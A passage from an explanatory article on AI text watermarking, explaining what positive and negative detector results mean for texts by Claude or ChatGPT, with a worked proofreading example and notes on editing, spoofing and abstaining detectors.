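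In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and gives researchers first access to detection. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests showed editing can weaken the mark.

### What a positive result means in practice

A positive result means that the model probably chose some of the words in a text. It does not establish who wrote the text, because Claude could have composed it, translated it from a human essay or heavily rewritten a human draft. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. The result also doesn't identify the person who used Claude.

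A translation by Claude can carry a strong watermark even though every idea in it came from a person, because Claude chooses every word. Proofreading usually leaves much less evidence. Even if Claude writes out the whole text again, each copied word has a probability close to 1, so only the corrections carry the mark.

Suppose a proofread text has 400 tokens. In 20 of them, all corrections, the model had as much choice as in the weather example, and the rest were certain. With exponential-minimum sampling, the test statistic would average about 387, compared with 400 for unrelated text. The p-value would be about 0.27, far too high to count as evidence. Axios warns that if companies use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases, the releases could carry an AI signature. By this calculation, the risk is real for translations and extensive rewrites but small for light corrections.

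People may also change a marked text later, quote part of it or paste it into something else. A teacher who gets a positive result for an essay might be looking at a few paragraphs by Claude, a translation of the student's own work or a long quotation. The teacher would need other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student, to tell these apart. Someone may also have forged the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this kind of forgery, called spoofing, among the known weaknesses of such methods.

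A detector can make fewer mistakes by giving a verdict only when its score is decisive. Dathathri and colleagues tested such a detector, set to catch 95% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1% among the texts it judges. Some texts get no verdict, but that may be preferable where a false accusation would do serious harm.

A negative result still does not show that a person wrote the text. The text may come from an older Claude model with non-default settings, for example, or from ChatGPT outside the EU. It may also come from an open model, since anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave the watermark out.
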